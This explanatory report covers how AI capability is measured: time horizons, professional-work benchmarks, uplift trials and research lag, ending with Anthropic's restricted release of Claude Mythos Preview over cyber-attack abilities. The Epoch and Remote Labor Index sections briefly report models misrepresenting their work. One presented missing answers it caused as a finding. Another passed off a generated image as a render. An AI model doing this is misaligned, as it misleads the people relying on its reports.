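| 5.4 hours | 80% |
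| 8 hours | 74% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 54 hours | 35% |

On this curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon fails about a quarter of the tasks that take a person one working day. The 8-minute figure depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

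### The November 2026 results

METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. Most of the tasks used in the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added more tasks in January, but the latest models still failed relatively few. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model passes almost every task, there is little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate would drop to half.

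In January, for example, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. A few weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, but by March thought the January forecast was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). In November, METR measured a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the January forecast, though the two sets of tasks differ.

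On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, but a trend fitted to many models doesn't have to pass through those two points. In a one-year forecast, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours at the faster rate and 195 at the slower one.

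On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who had tried them. They were weaker, though improving, on tasks that required judgement, which are hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason for the gap is that developers can train a model by trial and error more easily on code and mathematics, where a program can check each answer, than on choosing a research direction.

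### How precise a horizon is

Errors in the human times affect the horizons directly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's figures with different assumptions about those times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

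The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor too, and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong if the error differed between short and long tasks, for example because METR had assigned its best people to the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

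Another assumption is that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes, but beyond that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

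### Common misreadings

The hours in a model's 27-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long the model works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent that runs for days may only be repeating something easy. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or agents could share the work.

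The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, and its chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's human times also come from people who are new to the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks a professional who already knows the work would usually be faster. A task that METR rates at 27 hours might take an experienced employee much less time.

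Finally, a horizon measured on software tasks does not apply to all jobs. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed in length, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions, automatic scoring and no colleagues to consult.

The commentator Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are far shorter in real work. Naam extrapolated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026 and compared it with data OpenAI and Google had published on their internal AI use. The extrapolated horizon was 133 times OpenAI's (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

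The extrapolation explains part of this gap, since 26.7 hours at 80% success is about as long as the longest horizon METR measured at 50%. The illustrative curve above gives 5.4 hours at 80%, but even that is 27 times OpenAI's figure. Employees may also give models tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. The company data are still a good reason not to plan a project around a public horizon. A software manager can use the horizon to compare models or to make a first guess at how large a task to delegate, then adjust that guess based on the team's own results.

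### Three tests of finished work

Several organisations have tested whether models can produce work of professional quality. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, includes tasks such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The Remote Labor Index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses freelance projects, including 3D models, videos and web applications. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the index's July 2026 scores. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, most recently in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

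| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their work | 240 paid projects from freelancers | Regular work at Epoch |
| Grader | Experts in the same occupation, without knowing who did the work | Human evaluators | Epoch, by hand |
| Standard | At least as good as an expert's version | At least as good as the paid version, at a quality a client would accept | Everything Epoch expects of an employee |
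| Reported score | GPT-5.5: about 85% (April 2026) | Fable 5: 15.8% (July 2026) | Fable 5.2: 82% on average, but no task fully met (November 2026) |
| Question it can help answer | Which documents could a model draft? | How often could a client use the result without hiring anyone? | Which tasks could this employer hand over completely? |

GDPval scores usually combine wins and ties, so 50% does not mean equality. If two equally good workers tie on a share T of tasks, each wins or ties in

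(1 + T)/2

of the comparisons, or 60% if a fifth are ties. In the first round, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time, which was near the experts' level but still below it. Seven months later, GPT-5.5's 85% was well above it.

OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations from the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) consider this a mistake because the best models are too expensive for many kinds of work. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design and cybersecurity. That is a sensible choice for tracking where the most expensive models are worth their price, but GDPval is more useful to people who work in the omitted sectors, such as estate agents.

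### The freelance projects

The projects in the Remote Labor Index are larger than most benchmark tasks. According to the technology outlet 新智元 (*AI打工大排行*, 2026), the median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the 240 projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts but still looked unprofessional up close.

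The best score was 2.5% when the benchmark was released in October 2025. Some of the rise since then comes from changes in how the models were run. The Center gave the three newest models stronger scaffolds, in which a second agent criticises the work and the first revises it. It also allowed Fable 5 $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

新智元 reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. If Fable 5 had failed all of the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. The Center's later figure of 15.8% fits 38 successes in 240 projects, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, so Fable 5's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

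An AI with a 15.8% success rate can increase a client's total costs rather than reduce them by 15.8%. Suppose a client tries Fable 5 first on every $600 project, spends the full $150 each time, and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. The client saves an average of 0.158 × $600 = $95 per project in freelancer fees, which is less than the $150 spent on Fable 5, even before paying anyone to check the result. The client could do better by predicting which projects Fable 5 would complete successfully, reusing parts of failed attempts, or stopping hopeless attempts early.

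How long a project takes a person does not help with that prediction, because the models' success rates on these projects did not fall as that time rose. The Center therefore does not calculate time horizons for the projects. Models failed at some things that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

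The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. After the Center calibrated it on older models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of rendering it from its own crude 3D model. To notice this, a judge had to inspect the 3D model in the right program. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a developer track progress. But a client who relied on its acceptance rate would have expected nearly three times as many usable results as the human evaluators found.

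### Epoch's standard for its employees

Epoch's tasks include designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. In October 2026 it gave 11 of them to six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The work of the top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for a human employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) consider a task that scores 65% a failure because Epoch would reject the work or send it back for revision.

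Some of the faults were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that readers would have struggled to find the point.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

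Epoch's choice of tasks makes this failure look somewhat more complete than it is. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, models will fail everything that remains, however much they improve. An accurate summary should therefore mention the tasks that Epoch has already handed over to models.

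### Expert-level work that an employer rejects

GPT-5.5 matched or beat experts in about 85% of GDPval comparisons but in only 6.3% of freelance projects. Both results can be correct because the kinds of work are very different. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and come with the necessary instructions and files. The freelance projects often require a model to operate design or video software. At Epoch, the model must also find out what the organisation already knows and how it prefers its charts.

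The standards for success differ too. On GDPval, a model succeeds if the grader likes its version at least as much as one expert's, even if both need more work. In METR's study of coding patches, the standard was whether maintainers accepted the work. They rejected about a third of the human patches, so a model exactly as good as those programmers would also have about a third of its patches rejected.

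A high average can also hide a fault in almost every piece of work. Suppose an employer has ten requirements for a report, and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all ten is

0.82¹⁰ = 0.14,

so the employer would have to correct about six reports in seven. In practice, faults tend to occur together, which leaves more reports with no faults at all. Even so, someone has to find the 18% of requirements that the model missed, and that may take almost as long as checking everything.

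Whether such a draft is worth having depends on how long it takes to check and correct, which none of the three tests measures. If a person needs seven hours to write a report and two to check and correct the model's version, the model saves five hours, even though the employer would never accept its draft. If checking and correcting the draft takes eight hours, writing the report from scratch would have been quicker.

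### Measuring the time saved

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI affected the working time of 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for about five years on average, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to reduce their working time by 24% and afterwards believed the reduction had been 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI.

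The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. But the developers' impression of a 20% time saving was clearly wrong, even though they had just done the work. A company that surveys its staff about the time they save could get similarly wrong answers.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on 18 issues from two of the trial's projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the tests about 38% of the time, roughly what one would expect from a model with a horizon of about an hour. Yet none of the patches the researchers reviewed was ready to merge. They estimated that a patch that passed the tests would need another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time a developer would take to do the whole task.

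METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The true benefit was probably larger. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and did not submit tasks for which they especially wanted it, so the trial missed some of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR changed the study's design in response.

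METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tries a method that avoids both problems. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same machine-learning program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with working without AI. Making a program faster is also the kind of easily measured task that models do best.

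Most employers want to know whether their staff finish acceptable work sooner with the system, and a trial can answer that. A company can run one by randomly choosing which tasks staff do with AI and counting the time spent on checking and repairs. It will have to repeat the trial as models change. The developers in the trial that found a 19% slowdown mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, when the longest time horizon was about an hour, yet many people still cite the result as a finding about AI in general.

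## Studies that test old models and draw conclusions about "AI"

Researchers also cite each other's results without giving the date or the models tested, as many people do with METR's 19% slowdown. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects examples from natural language processing, the field that builds programs for handling text and speech. Bowman uses "underclaiming" to mean making the best current systems look much less capable than they are.

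### How underclaiming happens

In 2017, Jia and Liang tested programs that answer questions about a short passage. When they added a misleading sentence to each passage, people still answered correctly, but the best program's score fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. Two years later, a model called XLNet scored 89 on the original passages and 69 on the altered ones. Yet in 2020 an award-winning paper cited the 2017 experiment as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Other papers made similar statements without naming the programs that had failed.

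Careful analysis takes time, which causes a milder form of the same problem. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. Researchers could often have run the same analysis on a newer model with almost no extra work, and the results might have been very different. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96% right. Ten papers are a small sample, and at another conference later that year the models studied were typically two years old instead of nearly three. Still, anyone who reviewed the literature would have been comparing the strengths of new models with the weaknesses of old ones.

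Some underclaiming comes from the ambiguity of the word "meaning". In 2020, Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts this argument but notes that it can't be used to predict how well a system handles tasks that consist entirely of text. A program that built a rich internal model of the world from text alone could use that model to translate well and still lack meaning in this sense. Other researchers nevertheless cited the argument as if it showed that language models performed badly. One paper used it to justify a new training technique that also relied on text alone and so could not remove the limit.

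Adversarial test sets, which consist of questions that a particular model gets wrong, are also easy to misread. Suppose model A answers 9,500 of 10,000 questions correctly, and researchers make a test from the other 500. A scores 0% on it. Model B, which is just as accurate but makes unrelated mistakes, scores about 95%. The test can help researchers find A's weaknesses, but neither score measures how capable the models are. A careful person could also score 0% on a test made from the questions on which they disagreed with most annotators. Bowman found several papers that cited low scores on such tests as evidence of what language models cannot do, without mentioning how the researchers had chosen the questions.

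### Why understatement can weaken oversight

Bowman acknowledges that hype can lead people to use unreliable systems where they do serious harm, and gives Microsoft's claim about human-level translation as a clear example of hype. Bowman blames some of the pessimism on poor benchmarks, because impressive scores had so often led to disappointment that it was reasonable to doubt new ones.

Exaggerated pessimism can backfire. Researchers who worry about biased hiring software might stress that it "does not understand language" to discourage employers from using it. An employer who finds the software useful will then have little reason to trust those researchers and may ignore their accurate warning about bias. Understatement also leaves governments and researchers less time to prepare for more capable systems. Bowman does not measure either effect. The account of how employers would react is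 plausible, but nobody has tested it in the cases the paper describes.

Bowman asks researchers who report a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether they had designed the test to trick it. No matching rule applies to successes, because developers usually try to preserve a model's successes in the next version and fix its failures. An old model's success is therefore fairly good evidence that newer models can do the task, while its failure is weak evidence that they can't.

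### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Bowman's examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is. In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor tried to measure how often it occurs across thousands of papers. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, to compare the models in those papers with the best ones available.

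The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, resembles the way examiners compare students who took different exams. Models that took several benchmarks reveal how difficult each one is relative to the others, and this makes it possible to compare models that took different sets. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

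C is the model's ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all three from the results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra.

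An ECI score, such as 150, is meaningful only when compared with another model's score. The table shows what a weaker model would score on two benchmarks if the best model scored 80%: WeirdML, which tests machine-learning work (α = 0.08), and ARC-AGI, which tests abstract reasoning (α = 0.21).

| Points behind the best model | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 3.52 | 75% | 66% |
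| 10.45 | 63% | 31% |

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points on the index corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, a model 10.45 points behind would have about a quarter of the best model's horizon.

Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which raises the models' ECI. A specialised model may also have a low ECI but be excellent in its own field. Specialised models hardly affect the results of *Frontier Lag*, because only 11 of the 12,668 papers it scored relied on a coding model and none relied on a model made for medicine, law or education. But a general index may be a poor guide to how much two general models differ at a specific task, such as reading X-rays.

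### What the audit found

Gringras and Salahshoor found 112,303 records in a database of scholarly publications by searching for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. They used a DeepSeek language model to screen the titles and abstracts. It selected 18,574 papers that tested a named model on practical work, in fields such as medicine, law or education, and reported a numerical result. If a paper tested several models, the researchers counted the one with the highest ECI.

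The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time of the test. That is about a third larger than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was largest in education, at 12.63 points, and smallest in scientific reasoning, at 3.09. About 17% of papers tested the best available model.

The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year. Researchers were switching to better models, but not fast enough to keep up with the best ones, which improved by about 12.5 points a year.

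### Age, tier and settings

A tested model can be behind the best available models because it is old, which the audit calls temporal lag, or because it is a cheaper version of a current model, which the audit calls tier lag. A study that tests GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o is available has tier lag even if both models are new. Papers may also omit the model's configuration, so readers cannot tell whether it had the tools or reasoning time it needed.

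The evidence on tier lag is fragile. In 4,014 papers, the tested model had a better sibling released within 90 days of it, and the median difference between the two was 12.63 points. The calculation omits papers whose model had no better sibling, so it cannot show that tier lag is common. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the audit's data places exactly 90 days apart. By OpenAI's release date for GPT-4, they are 91 days apart, over the 90-day limit, and using that date lowers the median to 8.54 points.

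The evidence on missing settings is stronger. Of 1,044 abstracts about models with a reasoning mode, only 23 (2.2%) stated whether it was on. Abstracts are short, but even among full texts, only 21.2% gave this information. Just 5.6% of the full texts about models that could use tools stated whether the model had access to any. *Frontier Lag* also cites an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 papers in leading medical journals. Nearly all named the model version, but only half gave the exact prompt and 6.3% stated whether the model could search the web.

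To illustrate how these omissions might add up, Gringras and Salahshoor start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and remove one advantage after another until they reach 9.9%. The final figure is an estimate. They inferred six of the nine steps from other comparisons, and each of the three measured steps also switches to an older model.

### How large the gap really is

The headline gap of 10.45 points depends heavily on assumed test dates. Only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the researchers ran their tests. For the other papers, the audit usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. An earlier test date makes the gap smaller because the best model available then was weaker. The median gap is 3.83 points if every undated test took place a year before publication, and 14.84 points if every one took place on the day of publication.

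The median was 3.52 points for the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an ECI. These papers may not be typical, since medical researchers gave dates much more often than researchers who tested coding. But this figure does not depend on the guess, and it is only a third of the headline result.

The audit counted papers that named only "ChatGPT" as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, even in 2025, when ChatGPT users normally got a newer model. For that year, the data list GPT-3.5 or an older model as the best model in 810 papers, but only 174 of those papers named such a model. When the researchers instead used the date to choose the likely ChatGPT model, the overall median fell to 9.01 points.

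These corrections reduce the gap at the time of the test, but people read the paper later. At 12.5 points a year, a six-month wait for publication adds about six points, and the gap keeps growing while people continue to cite the paper. GPT-5 was 24 points behind the best model by November 2026, so by then even a study that tested it on its release day was a badly outdated guide to the best AI.

A gap between the tested model and the frontier does not prove that a finding is wrong, as *Frontier Lag* acknowledges. The paper did not repeat any of the experiments with better models, and a newer model might fail the same test. It also found no sign that papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. Testing old models may therefore make positive findings too modest as well as negative findings too pessimistic.

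In some fields, a better model did change the results. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* reviews studies of AI advice to the specialists who meet to plan cancer treatment. Studies that used GPT-3.5 consistently reported more hallucinations and less agreement with the specialists than later studies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The studies used different patients, so the model may not explain the whole improvement. The review also found exceptions to the general ranking. For example, Llama-3, which anyone can download, was better than GPT-4o at identifying whether treatment for head and neck cancer aimed to cure the patient or relieve symptoms.

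### From one model to "AI"

A study of an old model misleads people less if its conclusion names the model. *Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5% of abstracts instead drew a conclusion about AI or language models in general. The program that classified the abstracts flagged only about 42%, but a comparison with human coders showed that it missed a quarter of the general conclusions and wrongly flagged about 5% of the specific ones. If s is the true share, then

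0.75s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.42,

which gives s = 0.53, close to the published estimate. The two human coders did not always agree. Using one coder's labels alone would give 50.2%, and using the other's would give 58.6%. Whatever the exact share, the odds of a general conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

A general conclusion may be reasonable if a study tested many leading models, but the audit did not separate such studies from those that generalized from one weak model. The audit's stricter measure counts only papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind, left out or limited important settings, and drew a general conclusion without comparing the model with people. In fields where one would expect a human comparison, 8.9% of papers met all these conditions.

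Research on government has a broader version of this problem, because "AI" there can mean anything from a fixed set of rules to a chatbot. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, distinguish five types:

| Type | How it works |
|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Follows rules that people wrote |
| Glass-box | Learns rules from data that people can read |
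| Black-box | Learns from data in a way that people cannot read, usually to produce a score or a yes-or-no answer |
| General-purpose | Handles many tasks, as large language models do |
| Agentic | Pursues goals and takes actions over many steps |

The type of system affects what a citizen can do about a bad decision. Suppose benefits software has a rule that rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than six months. The rule might discriminate against women who took maternity leave, but a lawyer can read it and challenge it. If a black-box model had learned a similar pattern, nobody could find it by reading the code.

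The researchers examined 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025. In 55%, they could not tell which type of system the paper had studied. In 31%, the introduction relied on concerns about a different type of system from the one studied, such as a paper that opens with the dangers of opaque risk scores and then studies a program with readable rules. In 41%, at least one conclusion went further than the system studied could support. Only 11 papers clearly studied general-purpose systems and none studied agents, so general conclusions about "AI in government" often rested on studies of much simpler software. These rates did not change significantly over the period.

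One questionable statement was enough to put a paper in the second or third group, so 41% is not the share of all conclusions that were too broad. A second researcher checked each problem that the first had found and rejected 14% of them, but did not look for problems the first had missed, which makes the figures conservative. Rystrøm and colleagues had too few papers coded twice to estimate how often two people would independently agree. They also chose papers by citations, so their results describe influential research better than typical research.

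### Medical trials and publication delays

Two studies from late 2026 measured the lag in time rather than ability. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) analysed 11,628 medical publications. At the start of 2023, the newest model named in a paper was on average four months old at publication. By the second quarter of 2026, it was 18 months old. Researchers did switch to newer models, but too slowly to stop the lag from growing. If they had kept to the mix of model families they used in 2023, the average would have reached almost 33 months.

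Randomised trials, which provide some of the strongest evidence about medical treatments, tested even older models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints (papers released before peer review). Half of the trials that named a model did not specify the version, so other researchers cannot tell which one was tested.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute trials' lag to the choice of model, not to how long trials take. They found that 62% of trials tested a model family that its developer no longer updated. Among studies of families that developers still updated, trials lagged no further behind than other research.

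This comparison does not rule out slowness as a cause. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 when it was new and took two years would count as a study of a discontinued family because it took so long. The measure also credits families that are still receiving updates with their later releases, which can make a slow trial look current. And only 22 trials tested such a family. Slow trials and outdated choices probably both contribute. Either way, they sensibly advise researchers to choose the newest model when they register a trial and to design the trial so that they can replace the model later.

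*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined how much of the delay comes from journals. Across 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026, the newest model each one tested had a median age of 474 days. By 2026, 97% of publications whose model had an identifiable successor came out after that successor.

In 545 journal articles, the tested model was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript. The journal then took a median of 137 days to publish it. Among the articles published after the model's successor was released, 80.6% reached the journal after that release. Faster peer review would help, but most of the delay comes earlier, while researchers choose models, run tests, write up results and perhaps submit to other journals first.

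The yearly median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531. This trend is less certain than the overall result because nearly all the earlier papers came from existing reviews, while most of the later ones came from new searches. Gabashvili also cautions that the release of a successor does not invalidate a finding about the earlier model.

### The case for testing older models

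In June 2026, the physician Vinay Prasad called a newly published comparison of medical AI systems "already obsolete" because its latest tests were four months old. At the average rate in *Frontier Lag*, four months of progress is about four ECI points. That could change a close ranking, but a large difference between systems would still be useful evidence.

Studying older models also has scientific advantages. Researchers can reproduce earlier results on a model that has not changed and investigate why it succeeds or fails. This works best with models they can download, since a company may change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Peer review may delay a study by a few months, but it can catch mistakes that matter more than the delay. A randomised trial can show whether patients do better when doctors use a system, which a quick test of the latest model on exam questions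 cannot.

The best models are expensive, too. Running Fable 5 on all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index would cost $36,000 at the limit of $150 per project. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders pay for access to leading models, because otherwise only well-funded groups could test them thoroughly.

Many people also use older or cheaper systems. More than 100 organisations still used the first version of Epic's sepsis model three years after the second came out, so a study of the first version was directly relevant to them. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots’ answers to LLM-generated clinical questions*, planned in October 2024 and published in 2026, deliberately tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots. Such a study may be a better guide to what the public sees than a test of an expensive model with every tool switched on.

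Gringras and Salahshoor planned to compare the papers with the best reasonably cheap model of the time, but lacked the historical prices to do so. Their results therefore show how far research lags behind the best AI rather than the AI that most people use.

This defence justifies testing an old or cheap model, but not drawing a conclusion about all AI. Suppose that in March 2025, GPT-4o mini, with no tools or web access, correctly diagnoses 52 of 100 cases, while doctors diagnose 70. "Language models fail at diagnosis" would be far too broad a conclusion. "In March 2025, GPT-4o mini without tools or web access diagnosed 52% of these cases, compared with 70% for doctors" stays true however much later models improve. *Frontier Lag* proposes a checklist, VERSIO-AI, that would require such details.

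### Influence on guidelines and policy

There is little evidence that outdated studies have changed medical guidelines or government policy. *Frontier Lag* describes how an abstract might mislead a doctor or official, but the example is hypothetical and the audit did not trace citations. Bowman traced misleading citations only between research papers. Rystrøm and colleagues show that influential papers on government are often imprecise, but citations by other researchers do not show that officials acted on those papers.

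Literature reviews are a likely route for old results to reach guidelines, since guideline writers often rely on them. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that, among medical reviews and trials whose titles or abstracts named a model, reviews were about as likely as trials to cover only discontinued families, and only 37% of these reviews specified a version. These findings are a reason for concern, but they do not show that any guideline reached the wrong conclusion. To find out, researchers would have to identify the models used in the studies a guideline cites, repeat the important tests with the systems doctors now use, and check whether the recommendation still holds.

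## Claude Mythos Preview: claims of dangerous ability and the decision to restrict release

In April 2026 Anthropic had to describe Claude Mythos Preview, a model its staff had been using for only six weeks, and it decided not to release the model to the public. Its evidence was much more recent than that in medical research, where published results are often about models more than a year old.

### What Anthropic announced

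Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Security researchers call such flaws zero-day vulnerabilities because the software's makers have had no time to fix them.

Attackers could have used this ability to break into systems, so Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. The programme, called Project Glasswing, would give these organisations a chance to repair their software before attackers had an equally capable model.

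Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it uses to manage catastrophic risks, did not require it to restrict the release, and according to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from that policy. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed three dangers: chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developer's wishes, and AI that greatly speeds up research in sensitive fields. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and it covered hacking in a separate section. Someone who read only the policy would not have predicted the restriction, and Anthropic could have dropped the restriction without breaking the policy.

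### Acting on what tests cannot rule out

Capability thresholds commit a developer to stronger safeguards when a model reaches them, but it is often hard to tell whether a model has. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold, but it still gave Mythos Preview strong safeguards, including programs that check the model's conversations in real time.

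A model meets a higher threshold if it can "significantly help" a team that wants a new weapon capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of this threshold, partly because nobody in a trial with biology graduates produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Read literally, the threshold already covers many models, since they make scientists more productive in general. Anthropic explained that it had meant something narrower and would probably revise the wording.

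Developers have good reason to add safeguards before they are sure that a model has a dangerous ability. The accounts office's rule for checking invoices also applies to safeguards. If the harm they would prevent is 50 times the harm they cause through delays and blocked legitimate work, they are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model has the ability is above 2%.

A developer that says it "cannot rule out" an ability is describing its evidence. The model may have the ability, or the tests may be too weak to tell. Anthropic had fewer useful tests for Mythos Preview than for earlier models, because it scored at or near the maximum on many of the objectively scored ones. The company had to rely more on trends in past results and on its own staff's impressions. Late in the process, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

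To avoid underestimating the model's abilities, Anthropic ran its automated weapons tests on several versions, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score. This biases the result upward, which is useful in a safety test because the developer wants to know the most that the model might do. The same practice would be misleading in an advertisement, just as reporting the best of 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena inflates a model's rating.

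### What the UK institute measured

The best independent evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that builds its own tests for advanced AI models and has no model to sell. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* first reports results on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

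Each challenge tests a narrow skill, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack in many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network and requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

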